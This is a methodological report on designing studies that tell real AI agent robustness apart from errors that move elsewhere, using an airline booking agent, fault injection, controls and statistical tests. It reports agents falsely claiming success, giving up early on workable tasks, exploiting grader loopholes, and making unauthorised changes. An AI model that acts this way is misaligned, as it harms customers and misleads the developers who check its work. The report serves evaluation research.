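# Study designs that separate genuine agent robustness from redistributed error

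## Why a higher success rate does not show that an agent is more robust

An AI agent is a language model that acts in several steps through tools, such as a shell, a web browser or a database. An agent is robust if it keeps performing well when conditions vary, such as when a service is slow, a tool disappears or a user words the same request differently. Developers try to make agents more robust by training them, rewriting their instructions or changing the software around them, and they usually report the result as a success rate, the share of tasks that the agent completes. A higher rate may mean that the old errors have gone or that they have moved somewhere nobody was counting. It is impossible to tell which from the success rate alone, so most of the work in a good study of agent robustness goes into finding out by other means.

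### A booking tool that times out

A customer asks an airline's assistant to move a flight from Tuesday to Thursday. The assistant is an agent with four tools, which look up reservations, search for flights, change reservations and send email. The agent looks up the reservation, finds a free seat on Thursday and calls the change tool, which moves the passenger and charges a fee. After thirty seconds without a response, the agent receives a timeout error.

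A timeout is the longest time a client will wait for a request to complete. The Amazon Builders' Library article *Timeouts, retries, and backoff with jitter* warns that reaching a timeout does not show that the request had no effect. The request may never have reached the airline's server. The server may have moved the passenger and charged the fee, but the reply got lost. Or the request may still be on its way and take effect a minute later. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) separates the response channel (what the agent sees) from the effect channel (what happened on the server). The agent sees the same response in all three cases, even though the effects differ.

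The agent has to choose without knowing whether the change went through. If it calls the change tool again, it may charge the customer twice. If it stops, the customer may still be on the Tuesday flight. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) treats this as the basic dilemma of any write (an action that changes stored data) that fails ambiguously. Looking up the reservation before trying again is sensible, and it works if the first request has already taken effect or failed for good. But if that request is still in transit, the lookup shows Tuesday, the agent tries again, and both requests go through. The agent can also tell the customer that it doesn't know whether the change succeeded, which is honest but leaves the job undone.

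This case illustrates most of the terms a study needs. The harness is the software around the model. It gives the model its tools and instructions, carries out the tool calls and enforces limits, here perhaps a maximum of fifteen calls. A run is one attempt by the agent at one task, and its trajectory is the full record of every message, tool call and tool result. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls these a "trial" and a "transcript". It points out that evaluating an agent means evaluating the model and the harness together. It also distinguishes the outcome of a run from what the agent says at the end. An agent can write that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the airline's database holds the reservation.

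The timeout is a fault, meaning a problem in the agent's environment rather than a mistake by the agent. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) uses four faults: a timeout, a missing tool, a renamed parameter, and a correctly formatted result with the wrong content. Kraishan calls the first three loud because the agent sees an error message. The fourth is quiet because the call succeeds and returns a plausible fare, so the agent has to infer that something is wrong.

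In fault injection, as *SSCBench* (2026) describes it, researchers pick a task, introduce a controlled error at some point where the agent uses a tool, record the trajectory and score what follows. Engineers have tested conventional software this way for decades, and some companies do it to their own live services. Researchers also need to run the same tasks without an injected fault, as a clean condition. If an agent can't change a reservation even in the clean condition, we learn little about how it handles timeouts from seeing it fail after one.

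### What a claim of robustness asserts

In ordinary speech a thing is simply robust, the way a coffee machine is. Freiesleben and Grote (2023), in *Beyond generalization*, argue that this leaves out nearly everything one would need for a test. Their definition has four parts. There is a target, the thing that should stay stable, and a modifier, the thing that varies. There is a domain, the range of changes to the modifier that the claim covers. And there is a tolerance, because hardly any application needs perfect stability. Written out, a target *T* is robust to a modifier *M* over a domain *D* with tolerance *α* if

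d(*T*, *T* | do(*M* = *m*)) ≤ *α* for every *m* in *D*.

The function d measures how far the target has moved, and do(*M* = *m*) means setting the modifier to *m*, actually or hypothetically, rather than observing it at that value. Fault injection is one way to carry out that intervention.

Freiesleben and Grote wrote their definition with predictive models in mind, but it also fits the airline's agent well. The target is the share of requests that end with the right reservation, and the modifier is the behaviour of the change tool. The domain might be one timeout per run, on the first call to that tool, and the tolerance might be five percentage points. The robustness claim would then not cover two timeouts in a row or stale fares.

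How robust an agent appears depends partly on the measure used. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) defines fault robustness as accuracy under injected faults divided by accuracy in the clean condition, capped at 1. This is a reasonable way to separate robustness from ability, but the ratio can also rise because clean accuracy falls. For example, an agent that completes 80% of clean tasks and 60% of faulted ones scores 0.75. If retraining lowers its clean completion rate to 65% and leaves the faulted rate at 60%, its score rises to 0.92, although it has not become better at anything. *Evaluation and Benchmarking of LLM Agents*, a survey by Mohammadi, Li and colleagues (2025), describes a different measure, the proportion of induced failures that the agent handles appropriately, which can include explaining the problem to the user. An agent that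 stops after a timeout and reports it does well on this measure but gets no credit for task success.

A testable claim about robustness must specify the agent (model and harness), what it is compared with, the tasks, the faults and the measure. "The new version is more robust" is too vague for anyone to show that it is false. For an airline's agent, a testable claim might be that this model in this harness completes at least ten percentage points more of these reservation tasks after training than before when the tool for changing bookings times out once, whether or not the change took effect. It would also require that the agent lose no more than two points when there is no fault. A task counts as completed only if the customer has the right flight, is charged one fee and has no other changes to their records.

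### Where the errors can go

Suppose the airline's developers train the agent on timeouts and its success rate under timeouts goes up. The errors that used to lower that rate may still be occurring, and the developers would have at least six places to look for them.

- They may sit under types of fault that nobody tested. Repeating a call will often get past a timeout, but no amount of repeating repairs a fare that is a week out of date, and Mazumder and Lia (2026), in *AgentCheck*, inject both for that sort of reason. An agent whose whole remedy is to call again quotes the old fare.
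- They may have become silent failures. The agent used to write that it could not confirm the change; now it writes that the flight is on Thursday, and the reservation still reads Tuesday. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) uses the term "false success" for this mismatch between the agent's claim and the state of the system.
- The agent may give up early. It meets one timeout on a complicated trip with three connections, treats it as final and tells the customer to telephone, when a second call would have gone through. *ComplexMCP* (2026) has a good name for the habit, "strategic defeatism".
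- The damage may surface at later steps of the run. A small wrong action carries forward and narrows what the agent can do afterwards, as *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) explains, and *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) places the main danger in a first mistake that the agent never undoes. A real trajectory in *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) comes close to the airline case: without evidence that a flight booking had gone through, the agent created calendar events marked "confirmed" and told the user that everything was done.
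- Failures may be rarer and worse. The old agent left ten customers in a hundred on the wrong day. The new one leaves three on the wrong day and cancels a fourth customer's journey home.
- The errors may be of a sort that the grader does not check. In one task from AppWorld, a benchmark of simulated everyday apps, the agent has to request money from coworkers who have not paid for a dinner, and Abrich (2026), in *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers*, describes a run that asks one of them twice and passes. The airline's version is a second change fee on a reservation with the correct date.

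These problems affect the success rate in different ways. The second fee raises it directly, because the grader counts a wrong result as a right one. It never includes stale fares. Abandoned trips drop out if the developers divide by the tasks the agent attempted instead of the tasks it received. With silent or severe failures, the rate may be accurate, because fewer runs do fail, but it doesn't show that each remaining failure now harms the customer more. Rabanser and colleagues criticize mean success rates more generally for counting a harmless formatting error the same as a deleted file.

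### Why training can move errors instead of removing them

None of this requires the agent to be devious. In reinforcement learning, a common way to train agents, the agent attempts many tasks, a grader gives each run a reward, and training makes the kinds of behaviour that earned high rewards more likely. The reward depends only on what the grader checks and on the situations that came up during training.

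The developers write a program that reads the reservation at the end of the run and awards 1 if the date is Thursday and 0 otherwise. The agent might learn to look up the reservation after a timeout and call the change tool again only if the date has not changed, or it might learn to call again at once every time. Both behaviours earn 1 if they end with the right date, even in runs where calling again at once results in two fees. Abrich calls this kind of reward "indifferent", meaning that it neither corrects an agent that duplicates calls nor pushes an agent towards duplicating them. Other aspects of training then determine which behaviour the agent learns. A cap on the number of tool calls, for example, would be enough to favour calling again at once. Li makes the same point about research on recovery from tool failures, noting that "a duplicate costs nothing" where a study scores recovery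 by task success.

The injected faults matter as much. The simplest way to simulate a timeout is to intercept the call before it reaches the server and return an error. The first request then never takes effect, so retrying immediately is always correct, and even a perfect grader that counted fees would not penalize it. At a real airline, some timeouts occur even though the change went through, and an agent trained to retry immediately will charge those customers twice. Li's test environment includes pairs of faults that look identical to the agent and differ only in whether the service carried out the request. An agent that has encountered only one fault from such a pair has had no reason to learn the difference.

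Silent failures can also come from a separate mechanism, the scoring rule. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) note that most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". A guess with probability *p* of being right is then worth *p* on average, while admitting ignorance is worth zero, so guessing never scores worse. The paper is about answering questions, but the same arithmetic applies to an agent that doesn't know whether a change went through after a timeout, if the reward treats an honest report of uncertainty as a plain failure. Saying "done" is then worth the probability that the change went through. If a wrong claim instead carries a penalty *c*, claiming success is worth *p* − *c*(1 − *p*) on average, which is positive only if *p* is greater than *c*/(1 + *c*). With a penalty of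 3, the agent should be more than 75% sure before it reports success.

Penalties can be too severe, though. If scoring heavily penalizes a wrong claim or a double charge but doesn't penalize stopping, the best policy on any even slightly difficult task is to stop at the first sign of trouble, and abandoned bookings replace the errors. Anthropic gives a simpler example, in which developers who test only whether an agent searches the web when it should can end up with one that searches for almost everything.

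This can also happen without training. Suppose a developer edits the prompt or adds automatic retries to the harness, and keeps only the changes that raise the success rate. Like training, this process selects changes that suit the grader and the faults in the test.

### When the improvement is real

Success rates do sometimes rise because agents get better at dealing with faults. Suppose two versions of the airline's agent both went from 60 passes in a hundred faulted runs to 80. One has learned to look up the reservation before it tries again, and in its 20 new passes the customer is on the right flight and pays one fee. The other has learned to call again at once, and in most of its new passes the customer is charged a second fee. The success rate doesn't distinguish the two versions, and a real case is likely to be some mixture of them.

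Redistributing errors is sometimes an improvement in itself. If an agent fails as often as before but now tells the customer each time, most airlines would prefer it even though its success rate is unchanged.

A higher success rate can come from greater robustness or from errors that have moved elsewhere, so the study design has to distinguish the two. The order of work matters because a gap early on is hard to repair later. The researchers first state the claim and choose what to compare the new agent against. They build matched tasks and faults that training never used, and check that each injected fault tests what they say it tests. They equalise training, tokens and attempts across versions, since an agent that gets more tries will usually succeed more often. They also rule out contamination, the possibility that an agent has already met the test tasks or their answers. After the runs,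 they inspect what each one left behind without relying on the agent's own account, and judges who do not know which agent produced each trajectory grade the results. They measure how consistently the agent succeeds, using enough tasks and runs for the difference to mean something. Finally, they compare the whole range of outcomes, from clean success to serious harm. This report applies these standards to two published claims of improvement, though even a study that meets every standard leaves some questions about an agent open.

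## Stating the claim and choosing what to compare against

The airline's developers want to claim that training on timeouts made their agent more robust. Before any runs, they should write down exactly which quantity they will estimate, because if they leave details open until they see the results, they can easily choose the ones that favor their claim.

Clinical researchers call this quantity the estimand. The FDA's *E9(R1) Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials* (2021) explains how to define one, and *What Does a Skill Actually Do?* (Zhang, 2026) applies the five parts of that definition to agents. The parts are the population, the treatment, the outcome, the summary that compares the arms (the agent versions in the study), and the handling of events that interrupt a run, such as a crashed server or an exhausted token budget. The table states the airline's claim in this form, with faults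 as part of the population, and adds the smallest gain worth having and the harms that must not increase.

| Part of the claim | What the airline's developers write |
|---|---|
| Arms | The same model and harness before and after training on timeouts, plus a control arm |
| Tasks | Requests to change one booking, drawn at random from a reserved set |
| Faults | One timeout on the first call to the change tool; in half the runs the change went through |
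| Primary outcome | Right flight, one fee, no other change to the customer's records |
| Interrupted runs | Reaching the limit on tool calls is a failure; a crash of the test server is unknown |
| Smallest gain worth having | Ten percentage points more successes in faulted runs |
| Harms that must not grow | Silent failures may rise by less than two points; clean successes may fall by less than two |

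The row on faults can determine the result by itself. If an agent always retries the change tool immediately after a timeout, its success rate equals the share of timeouts in the test where the change had not gone through.

Interrupted runs need a rule too. *Estimand frameworks for causal inference in clinical research and regulatory decision making* (2026) describes several used in drug trials, one of which counts the interruption as part of the outcome. That rule suits runs in which the agent uses up its tool calls, since the customer still has no new booking, and dropping those runs would favour an agent that gets stuck on hard tasks. If the test server crashes, the outcome should be recorded as unknown, because the crash isn't evidence about the agent. Zhang adds that researchers must specify the unit of analysis, the number of runs per task, and how runs in different arms are related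 (they might be independent, share a random seed or branch from the same recorded state).

### Testing for a gain and for harm together

A study needs to measure success and harm separately because one run can contain both. In *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026), which covers 11 models and 201 office tasks, 12.8% of the runs that met the user's goal also included an unauthorised change. The figure was 4.1% on tasks with unambiguous instructions.

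The developers therefore run two kinds of test. A superiority test asks whether the new agent succeeds more often. A non-inferiority test asks whether it is worse by less than a stated margin. If *S* is the success rate, *F* is the share of all runs that end in silent failure, and *δ* is the margin, the claim requires that

- the lower limit of the 95% interval for *S*(new) − *S*(control) is above 0, and
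- the upper limit of the 95% interval for *F*(new) − *F*(control) is below *δ*.

Suppose each arm makes 500 runs with a timeout. Success rises from 60% to 71%, and silent failures rise from 4% to 5%. If the runs are independent, the interval for the gain in success is +5.1 to +16.9 points, so the new agent passes the superiority test. The interval for the change in silent failures is −1.6 to +3.6 points, which extends above the two-point margin, so the developers can't claim that silent failures stayed within bounds. A careless report would note only that an ordinary significance test found no significant difference in silent failures, and would omit that the share of failures that are silent rose from one in ten to about one in six.

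With 4,000 runs per arm and the same rates, the interval would shrink to between +0.1 and +1.9 points, and the agent would pass. It would still fail silently a little more often than before, but passing only means that the developers had said they could accept an increase of that size.

The developers also have to decide how to apply the ten-point minimum. The observed gain of 11 points exceeds it, but the interval's lower limit is 5.1. A strict rule would require the lower limit to be above ten. *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?* (2026) uses a looser rule, in which the interval has to support the direction and only the estimate has to reach the margin. Either rule is defensible if the developers choose it beforehand.

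The margin for harm should be based on how much harm users can tolerate. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) defines a margin as the largest difference that doesn't matter in practice, and recommends a smaller one where wrong actions have serious consequences. The European Medicines Agency says in its guideline on choosing margins for drug trials that no rule covers all situations. If 10,000 of the airline's requests hit a timeout each month, a margin of two percentage points would allow up to 200 more customers to wrongly believe they have changed flights, and the developers may well decide this is too many.

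*Operon-S1* (2026), a study of a controller for biomedical agents, sets its margin at 1.25 times the benchmark's run-to-run variation when there are five baseline rounds. This makes a verdict easier to reach, but it also permits a larger loss on a noisier benchmark, which is hard to justify to whoever bears the loss.

A failed non-inferiority test doesn't show that an agent is worse. In *Stateful CARS* (2026), four of six variants failed at a margin of 0.10 only because the intervals from 15 tasks were wider than the margin.

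### What the new agent has to beat

The developers can compare the fault-trained agent with both the original agent and a clean-trained agent, which gets the same amount of training on the same tasks without faults. The clean-trained agent is needed because training also gives an agent more practice with booking tasks, the tools and the expected answer format, any of which could raise its success rate under timeouts. If the original agent succeeds in 60% of faulted runs, the clean-trained agent in 72% and the fault-trained agent in 80%, then practice accounts for 12 of the 20 points gained and exposure to faults for eight.

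The study should still include the untouched agent. As Zhang points out, comparing a whole package with its absence shows whether to deploy it, and any extra computation is then part of the package. The clean-trained arm is meant to show why the package works. *Form, Not Content?* (2026) used placebo controls for both prompts and fine-tuning in small code models, and found that training on errors gave no advantage attributable to their content.

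Prompts and feedback raise a similar problem. A message that tells the agent how to recover also gives it another turn, and the extra turn may be all it needed. İşcan (2026), in *Falsification, Not Exposure*, shows how much the result can depend on the control. The study took 290 combinations of programming task and small model in which eight earlier attempts had all failed, and gave each arm four more attempts. Showing the model its failed code together with facts from running it solved 26 combinations, compared with eight for the failed code alone. It also solved 15 more than the failed code with generic bullet points in place of the facts. But starting afresh with no feedback also solved 26. İşcan cautions that this tie doesn't prove the two methods equivalent. Still, anyone who had tested the feedback only against the failed code would have recommended it, even though starting afresh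 solved just as many.

### AgentFaultBench: recovery advice against a neutral reminder

*AgentFaultBench* (Gupta, 2026) applies the same idea to agents that use tools. The agents work in an isolated installation of GitLab, a platform where programmers store files and track issues. Each agent has to read some files, check the existing issues, create one issue, write a report, verify the result and return a short answer in a fixed format. The prompt supplies the exact text of the issue and the report, so the tasks test execution rather than writing.

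When an agent tries to finish with required steps missing, the harness can send it a message and give it one more turn. In the guided arm, the message lists the unfinished steps and gives advice about retries and permissions. In the neutral arm, the message tells the agent to take one more ordinary turn and lets it keep or revise its answer. Even the neutral message reveals that the harness did not accept the agent's attempt to finish.

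An earlier experiment in the same paper shows why this control matters. GPT-4o mini made 144 runs in each of four arms. It succeeded in 44 with the basic harness, 72 with one automatic retry, 93 with the neutral message and 89 with advice. Advice appears to add 31 percentage points when compared with the basic harness, but its success rate is almost three points lower than the neutral message's. The neutral message can't explain all of that arm's lead over the basic harness, because the agent never received the message in 14 of the 49 pairs that the neutral arm won.

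The primary study has 1,944 planned runs, with two repetitions of each combination of nine tasks, two agent frameworks, three models, three message policies and six conditions. The conditions are a clean run, two rate limits (temporary refusals because of too many requests), a forged verification result, a burst of server errors and a permission that disappears partway through. The third message policy, an older form of guidance, is a secondary comparison.

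Gupta matched each guided run with the neutral run for the same model, task, framework, condition and repetition. A pair is a win if only the guided run succeeded, a loss if only the neutral run did, and a tie otherwise. The difference is wins minus losses, divided by the number of pairs with both outcomes known.

| Model | Known pairs | Wins | Losses | Ties | Difference (points) | Missing-outcome bounds |
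|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 216 of 216 | 2 | 20 | 194 | −8.33 | −8.33 to −8.33 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 209 of 216 | 8 | 8 | 193 | 0.00 | −3.24 to +1.39 |
| GPT-4.1 | 188 of 216 | 3 | 1 | 184 | +1.06 | −4.63 to +11.11 |

The bounds show how much the missing runs could change the result. Each of the 216 pairs contributes +1, 0 or −1. The lower bound gives every unknown outcome the value worst for advice, and the upper bound gives it the value best for advice. If the guided run succeeded and the neutral run is missing, for example, the pair can contribute only 0 or +1. For GPT-4.1, the 28 incomplete pairs could turn a net gain of two wins into a net loss of ten or a net gain of 24, so the small positive difference doesn't show whether advice helped or hurt. Chance variation between runs adds uncertainty that the bounds don't include.

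The score includes cases that no agent could complete. Once the permission disappears, both runs in every pair fail, so every pair ties. GPT-4o mini also failed every run with the burst of server errors, whichever message it got. All 22 of its wins and losses came from the 72 rate-limit pairs, where the difference is −25 points. This figure and the overall one are both correct for the faults they cover, but anyone who chose between them after seeing the data could pick the size of the effect. If blocked cases are kept, an agent that properly stops and reports the missing permission still counts as a failure, so studies should report a separate count of these honest failures beside the success rate.

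In all 20 losses, the guided agent received the advice, still had six tools available, called none of them and reported that the task was incomplete. It reported these failures honestly, but they were avoidable, since the neutral agent finished the same tasks. The advice ended with "If any required step remains blocked, report incomplete", which may have led the agent to stop. In a follow-up with 12 runs per arm, the agent succeeded 11 times without that sentence and nine times with it, a difference too small to identify the cause.

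The analysis should compare all runs by the arm to which Gupta assigned them, not only the runs in which a message arrived. The harness sends messages to agents that are already in difficulty, so receiving one is partly a sign of trouble. Across the three models, there were 23 wins or losses in which just one of the two agents received a message, and the agent without it succeeded in all 23.

The choice of primary outcome mattered too. Among 1,879 runs with known outcomes, 318 left the correct issue and report but failed the full requirements. All 318 lacked a valid final answer, and 311 had also skipped required reading. With the neutral message, GPT-4.1 met the full requirements in 17 of 32 clean runs, although all 32 left the correct files and issues. A reader who saw only the full score might conclude that the model couldn't do the work.

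Gupta checked the grading with a second program that shares no checking code with the first. It agreed on all 1,879 known outcomes and gave the expected answer on 241 constructed cases. But both programs read the same saved observations, so neither would detect an error in collecting them. No human reviewed the labels.

The study's configuration was fixed before data collection, but Gupta admits to choosing it as the primary study after reviewing a series of experiments. The nine tasks also come from only three families. A test that treats the tasks as independent gives *p* = 0.016 for GPT-4o mini's loss, while grouping them by family gives 0.25, the lowest value that three families allow.

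In the paper's other experiments, the much newer GPT-6.1 Sol had no wins and 17 losses with advice, which is some evidence that the harm is not limited to an old model. A revised policy, which combined advice with information from the harness's own records, raised GPT-4o mini's rate of correct final states by about ten points on six new but related tasks. Advice can therefore help or hurt depending on what it contains, and only a comparison with a neutral message can show which.

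### Lessons from failures against lessons without them

Many developers now improve agents by having a stronger model read their failures and write notes for them. Mitra and Saluja (2026) ask how much reading the failures contributes in *Agent Self-Improvement with Frozen Weights*. Their agent is Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model whose weights stay fixed. A larger teacher model proposes a note, tests it on development cases and keeps it if the score improves. Because this search could find useful notes even if the teacher saw no failures, the control arm uses the same teacher, procedure and budget limits but replaces the records of the agent's runs with a fixed sentence.

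The primary test covered 2,997 generated customer-service decisions. Accuracy was 70.3% with the standard harness, 76.8% with notes from the search without evidence, and 80.9% with notes based on failures. The registered comparison was between the two sets of notes, and the failure-based notes gained 4.0 points (95% interval 2.3 to 5.7). This passes the superiority test, but the estimate is below the five points that Mitra and Saluja had registered as worthwhile. Without the no-evidence control, they would have reported a gain of 10.5 points, about 60% of which came from a search that used no information about mistakes. Both sets of notes came from a teacher that already had the target rules, so the result measures how well it phrased them for the agent, not whether it could discover them.

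In full customer-service conversations, the notes based on failures showed no gain over the standard harness. The success rate was 81.6% with the notes and 82.9% without them (difference −1.3 points, interval −5.9 to +3.3). The notes did change the behaviour they targeted: the number of conversations in which the agent changed the items before the address fell from six to none.

Mitra and Saluja also screened single lessons for a function-calling benchmark. To pass, a lesson needed a credible gain of more than one point, no likely loss of more than one point in any group of tasks, and limited harm. None of the eight lessons written from failures passed, but one from the search without evidence did, with an estimated gain of 4.9 points. That lesson told the agent to look up the current directory if it didn't know it. On 120 held-out task scenarios, the lesson's estimated effect was −0.3 points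 (interval −3.7 to +3.1). A drop like this is expected after picking the best of several noisy estimates, so a lesson that passes a screen still needs a fresh test.

A neutral note did better than any of the lessons. It stated only that the agent could call functions and should handle each request, yet it scored 4.5 points above the standard harness on the held-out tasks (interval 0.7 to 8.4). Mitra and Saluja treat this result as exploratory because they did not correct for the number of comparisons. It suggests that some of a learned note's effect may come from having any note at all.

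Two model-based reviewers, without access to any trajectories, judged 146 of the benchmark's 240 held-out test items clearly defective, nearly always because the grader would mark a correct response wrong. Mitra and Saluja froze the list before they opened the results. On the remaining items, both sets of lessons scored about six points below the standard harness, although neither difference was significant after correction. They kept the official scores as primary, as their registered rule required, so the primary result rests mostly on items judged defective.

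### What preregistration protects against

Preregistration means recording the hypotheses, measures and analysis in a dated form before the data exist. Its main use is to guard against researchers changing them later without saying so. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) notes that most criteria for judging language models are written in ordinary language, so they are easy to reword after an inconvenient result. Its remedy is to lock the prompts, criteria and scoring scripts in a version history where any edit would show.

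Researchers can still change a preregistered plan if they disclose the change, so that readers can judge whether it was reasonable. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) reports two changes made after pilot data, one of which dropped an agent under a stopping rule set in advance.

A registered plan can still be flawed. Mitra and Saluja registered every primary comparison, but most of their benchmark items turned out to be defective. Registration also doesn't fix a weak control or unrepresentative faults. Even with a plan for each experiment, researchers can run many and put the most interesting one first, unless they list them all. *Bellman Language Models* (2026) lists all of its experiments, including missed targets and wrong forecasts.

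The date on a plan is also weaker evidence that the plan preceded the results in agent studies than in drug trials. Nobody can secretly run a thousand-patient drug trial and then register it. By Gupta's conservative accounting, the model fees for all 648 GPT-4o mini runs in the primary study totaled less than two dollars, so a researcher could run such a study privately several times and register the version that worked. Gupta distinguishes a plan frozen locally from public preregistration, which needs a separate timestamp, but even a public timestamp can't rule out earlier private runs.

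Researchers can make this harder by leaving part of the study outside their control. *Bellman Language Models* uses a public random number to select test tasks and publishes the draw with the plan. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) goes further and commits to a protocol for models that do not yet exist. Its plan is dated March 25, 2026, and the confirmatory test used the first eligible model released after that, so nobody could have tried the model while writing the plan.

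## Building matched test tasks and faults that training never used

The airline's developers have a written claim and a clean-trained agent to compare against. They now need tasks and faults for the test, and they have to keep some tasks and some types of fault out of training. Reusing the training set would be easier, but good results there wouldn't show whether the agent had learned to handle timeouts or only that a second call always goes through on those particular bookings.

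### Seen and new tasks, seen and new faults

Test tasks can be either seen in training or new, and so can fault types, which gives four test cells. The table lists what it means in each cell if the fault-trained agent beats the clean-trained agent.

| | Fault types used in training | Fault types never used in training |
|---|---|---|
| **Tasks used in training** | Training had an effect, though the agent may have memorised what works on these tasks | The agent copes with unfamiliar faults, at least when it knows the task |
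| **New tasks** | The agent can handle the trained faults in unfamiliar work | The agent can handle these unfamiliar faults in unfamiliar work |

Suppose the fault-trained agent leads by 15 points on training tasks with timeouts and by 8 on new tasks with timeouts. With stale fares, which it never met in training, it leads by 1 point on training tasks and trails by 3 on new ones. Nearly half of the 15-point lead came from familiarity with the tasks. The remaining 8 points reflect skill with timeouts, and the agent may have become slightly worse at handling stale fares. Developers who tested only timeouts would report the 8-point lead and miss the possible loss. Even a gain on new tasks with held-out faults would apply only to the fault types tested, so success with stale fares would be weak evidence that the agent can handle missing tools.

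New tasks also have to be about as hard as the old ones, or the difference between rows will reflect difficulty. The developers can match difficulty by reserving tasks at random from one pool before training starts. They can check the match with the original agent, which trained on neither set and should do about equally well on both. Fault types are harder to match, since there are only a few and some do more damage than others. The drop in the clean-trained agent's success rate under each type of fault shows how much there is to recover.

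A study that can't afford all four cells should keep the row of new tasks, because customers will bring new requests.

### What makes a fault type new

Developers should write down the simplest strategy that gets past every fault in training, then choose held-out faults that this strategy can't fix. An agent that always retries will still pass if the test only changes the error message from "request timed out" to "gateway timeout", because the type of fault is the same. It will also pass if the test only changes the random seed, which moves the same fault to a different call.

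Choosing faults that training never used requires sorting faults by mechanism. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) labels each type of fault by whether a retry can succeed. A retry can succeed after a dropped connection, but not after the service has suspended the account. *Bench2Robust* (2026) sets up episodes in which the agent must retry, switch to an equivalent tool or recognise that no route remains. After reinforcement learning, its agent kept a gain of 6.3 points on retail tasks held out of training. This is evidence about new tasks, but a claim about new faults would require leaving one of the three situations out of training as well. Kraishan's distinction between loud and quiet faults also matters. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) points out that a truncated result gives the agent no error message to reflect on, so it doesn't trigger a habit that starts with reading the error.

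Results can differ widely between fault mechanisms. Mazumder and Lia added automatic retries to the weakest of their five agents and replayed identical faults. The agent's success on one group of timeout cases rose from three in ten to ten in ten. On stale data, it stayed at three or four in ten, whatever fix they tried. Training also produces uneven results. *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?* (2026) found that agents trained by reinforcement learning adapted when a tool's response redirected them, but did worse when the tool returned nothing. The same pattern appeared when a real map service replaced the simulated tool.

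Three more things can vary within one type of fault, and a study should either match them between arms or deliberately hold some values out.

The fault rate is the easiest to get wrong. If each call fails independently with probability *p*, a run with *n* calls has at least one fault with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. If each call has a 25% chance of failing, that probability is 76% for five calls and 94% for ten. An agent that makes more calls therefore encounters more faults on average, and "a 25% fault rate" is ambiguous unless the researchers say whether they mean calls or runs.

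Persistence is how long a fault lasts. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes permanent faults, which recur on every call until someone repairs the cause; transient faults, which clear up without help; and intermittent faults, which come and go in bursts. An agent trained only on transient timeouts has learned that retrying works, so a permanent outage tests whether it ever stops retrying.

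A fault's position matters because a timeout on the first lookup costs the airline's customer nothing, while a timeout on the change tool may leave the customer with a fee. Kraishan controls position by firing each fault once, at a chosen step. Developers who trained with faults on the first call can reserve faults on later calls for testing. They still need to check that each fault tests the claim, since later tool calls reveal the true state in some runs but never do in others, as *SSCBench* notes.

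### Giving both arms the same faults

Random faults add noise to a comparison. If the new agent meets three timeouts and the control agent meets one, the control agent has an advantage unrelated to its robustness. Researchers who compare simulated systems have long dealt with this by feeding both systems the same random numbers, a technique called common random numbers.

Two runs that start from the same seed can still have faults in different places. A random number generator produces numbers in order, and each tool call uses the next one. Suppose the third number causes a timeout. The old agent's third call is to the change tool, so the change times out. The new agent makes an extra lookup first, so the lookup times out and the change goes through. *Realizing Common Random Numbers* (Buffalo, Pearson and Klein, 2026) describes the same problem in simulated epidemics. Even a placebo vaccine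 changes who falls ill later, because every check of whether it worked uses up a number. The paper's solution is to compute each number from the seed and the identity of the event, so that it doesn't depend on how many numbers were used before it.

Sakib (2026), in *Luck Is Not Skill*, applies this to agents. The key that identifies an event consists of the tool, the resource (such as a particular booking) and a count of how often this event has already occurred in the run. For the airline, with a fault rate of 25%, a schedule might contain these entries:

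| Tool | Resource | Repeat number | Draw | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change reservation | Booking 4417 | 1 | 0.12 | Timeout |
| Look up reservation | Booking 4417 | 1 | 0.66 | Works |
| Change reservation | Booking 4417 | 2 | 0.81 | Works |

Any agent that tries to change booking 4417 gets a timeout the first time and none the second time, however many lookups it makes in between. The key that determines the faults excludes free text, so an agent can't get a new draw by rewording its request. Sakib first keyed faults to the position of the call, but changed the design after calibration showed that this was a defect.

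Agents given equal fault draws can still face different conditions. One may already have triggered a rate limit that the other avoided, and an event that only one agent reaches has no counterpart in the other's run. An agent that makes more calls also encounters more faults.

### Why a shared schedule reduces the noise

Let *R* be 1 if a run succeeds and 0 if it fails. Sakib splits its variance into two parts. The environment variance, σ²env, measures how much the chance of success changes from one fault schedule to another. The policy variance, σ²pol, is what remains under a fixed schedule, mostly because the agent chooses its actions partly at random. For any two runs,

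Var(*R*₁ − *R*₂) = Var(*R*₁) + Var(*R*₂) − 2 Cov(*R*₁, *R*₂).

Each of the first two terms equals σ²env + σ²pol. If the runs have separate schedules, they are independent and their covariance is zero, so the variance of the difference is 2(σ²env + σ²pol). If they share a schedule, a harsh one lowers both runs' chances of success and a mild one raises them. The runs are otherwise independent given the schedule, so their covariance is σ²env, and subtracting it twice reduces the variance of the difference to 2σ²pol.

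For example, suppose half the schedules are mild, with a 90% chance of success, and half are harsh, with a 50% chance. The environment variance is then 0.04 and the policy variance 0.17. The variance of a difference is 0.42 with separate schedules and 0.34 with shared ones. The saving can be much larger when the environment accounts for more of the variance. In Sakib's experiments with tool faults, its share was 33% to 38% before training and 44% to 53% after. At a share of one half, researchers would need twice as many pairs of runs with separate schedules as with shared ones for the same precision.

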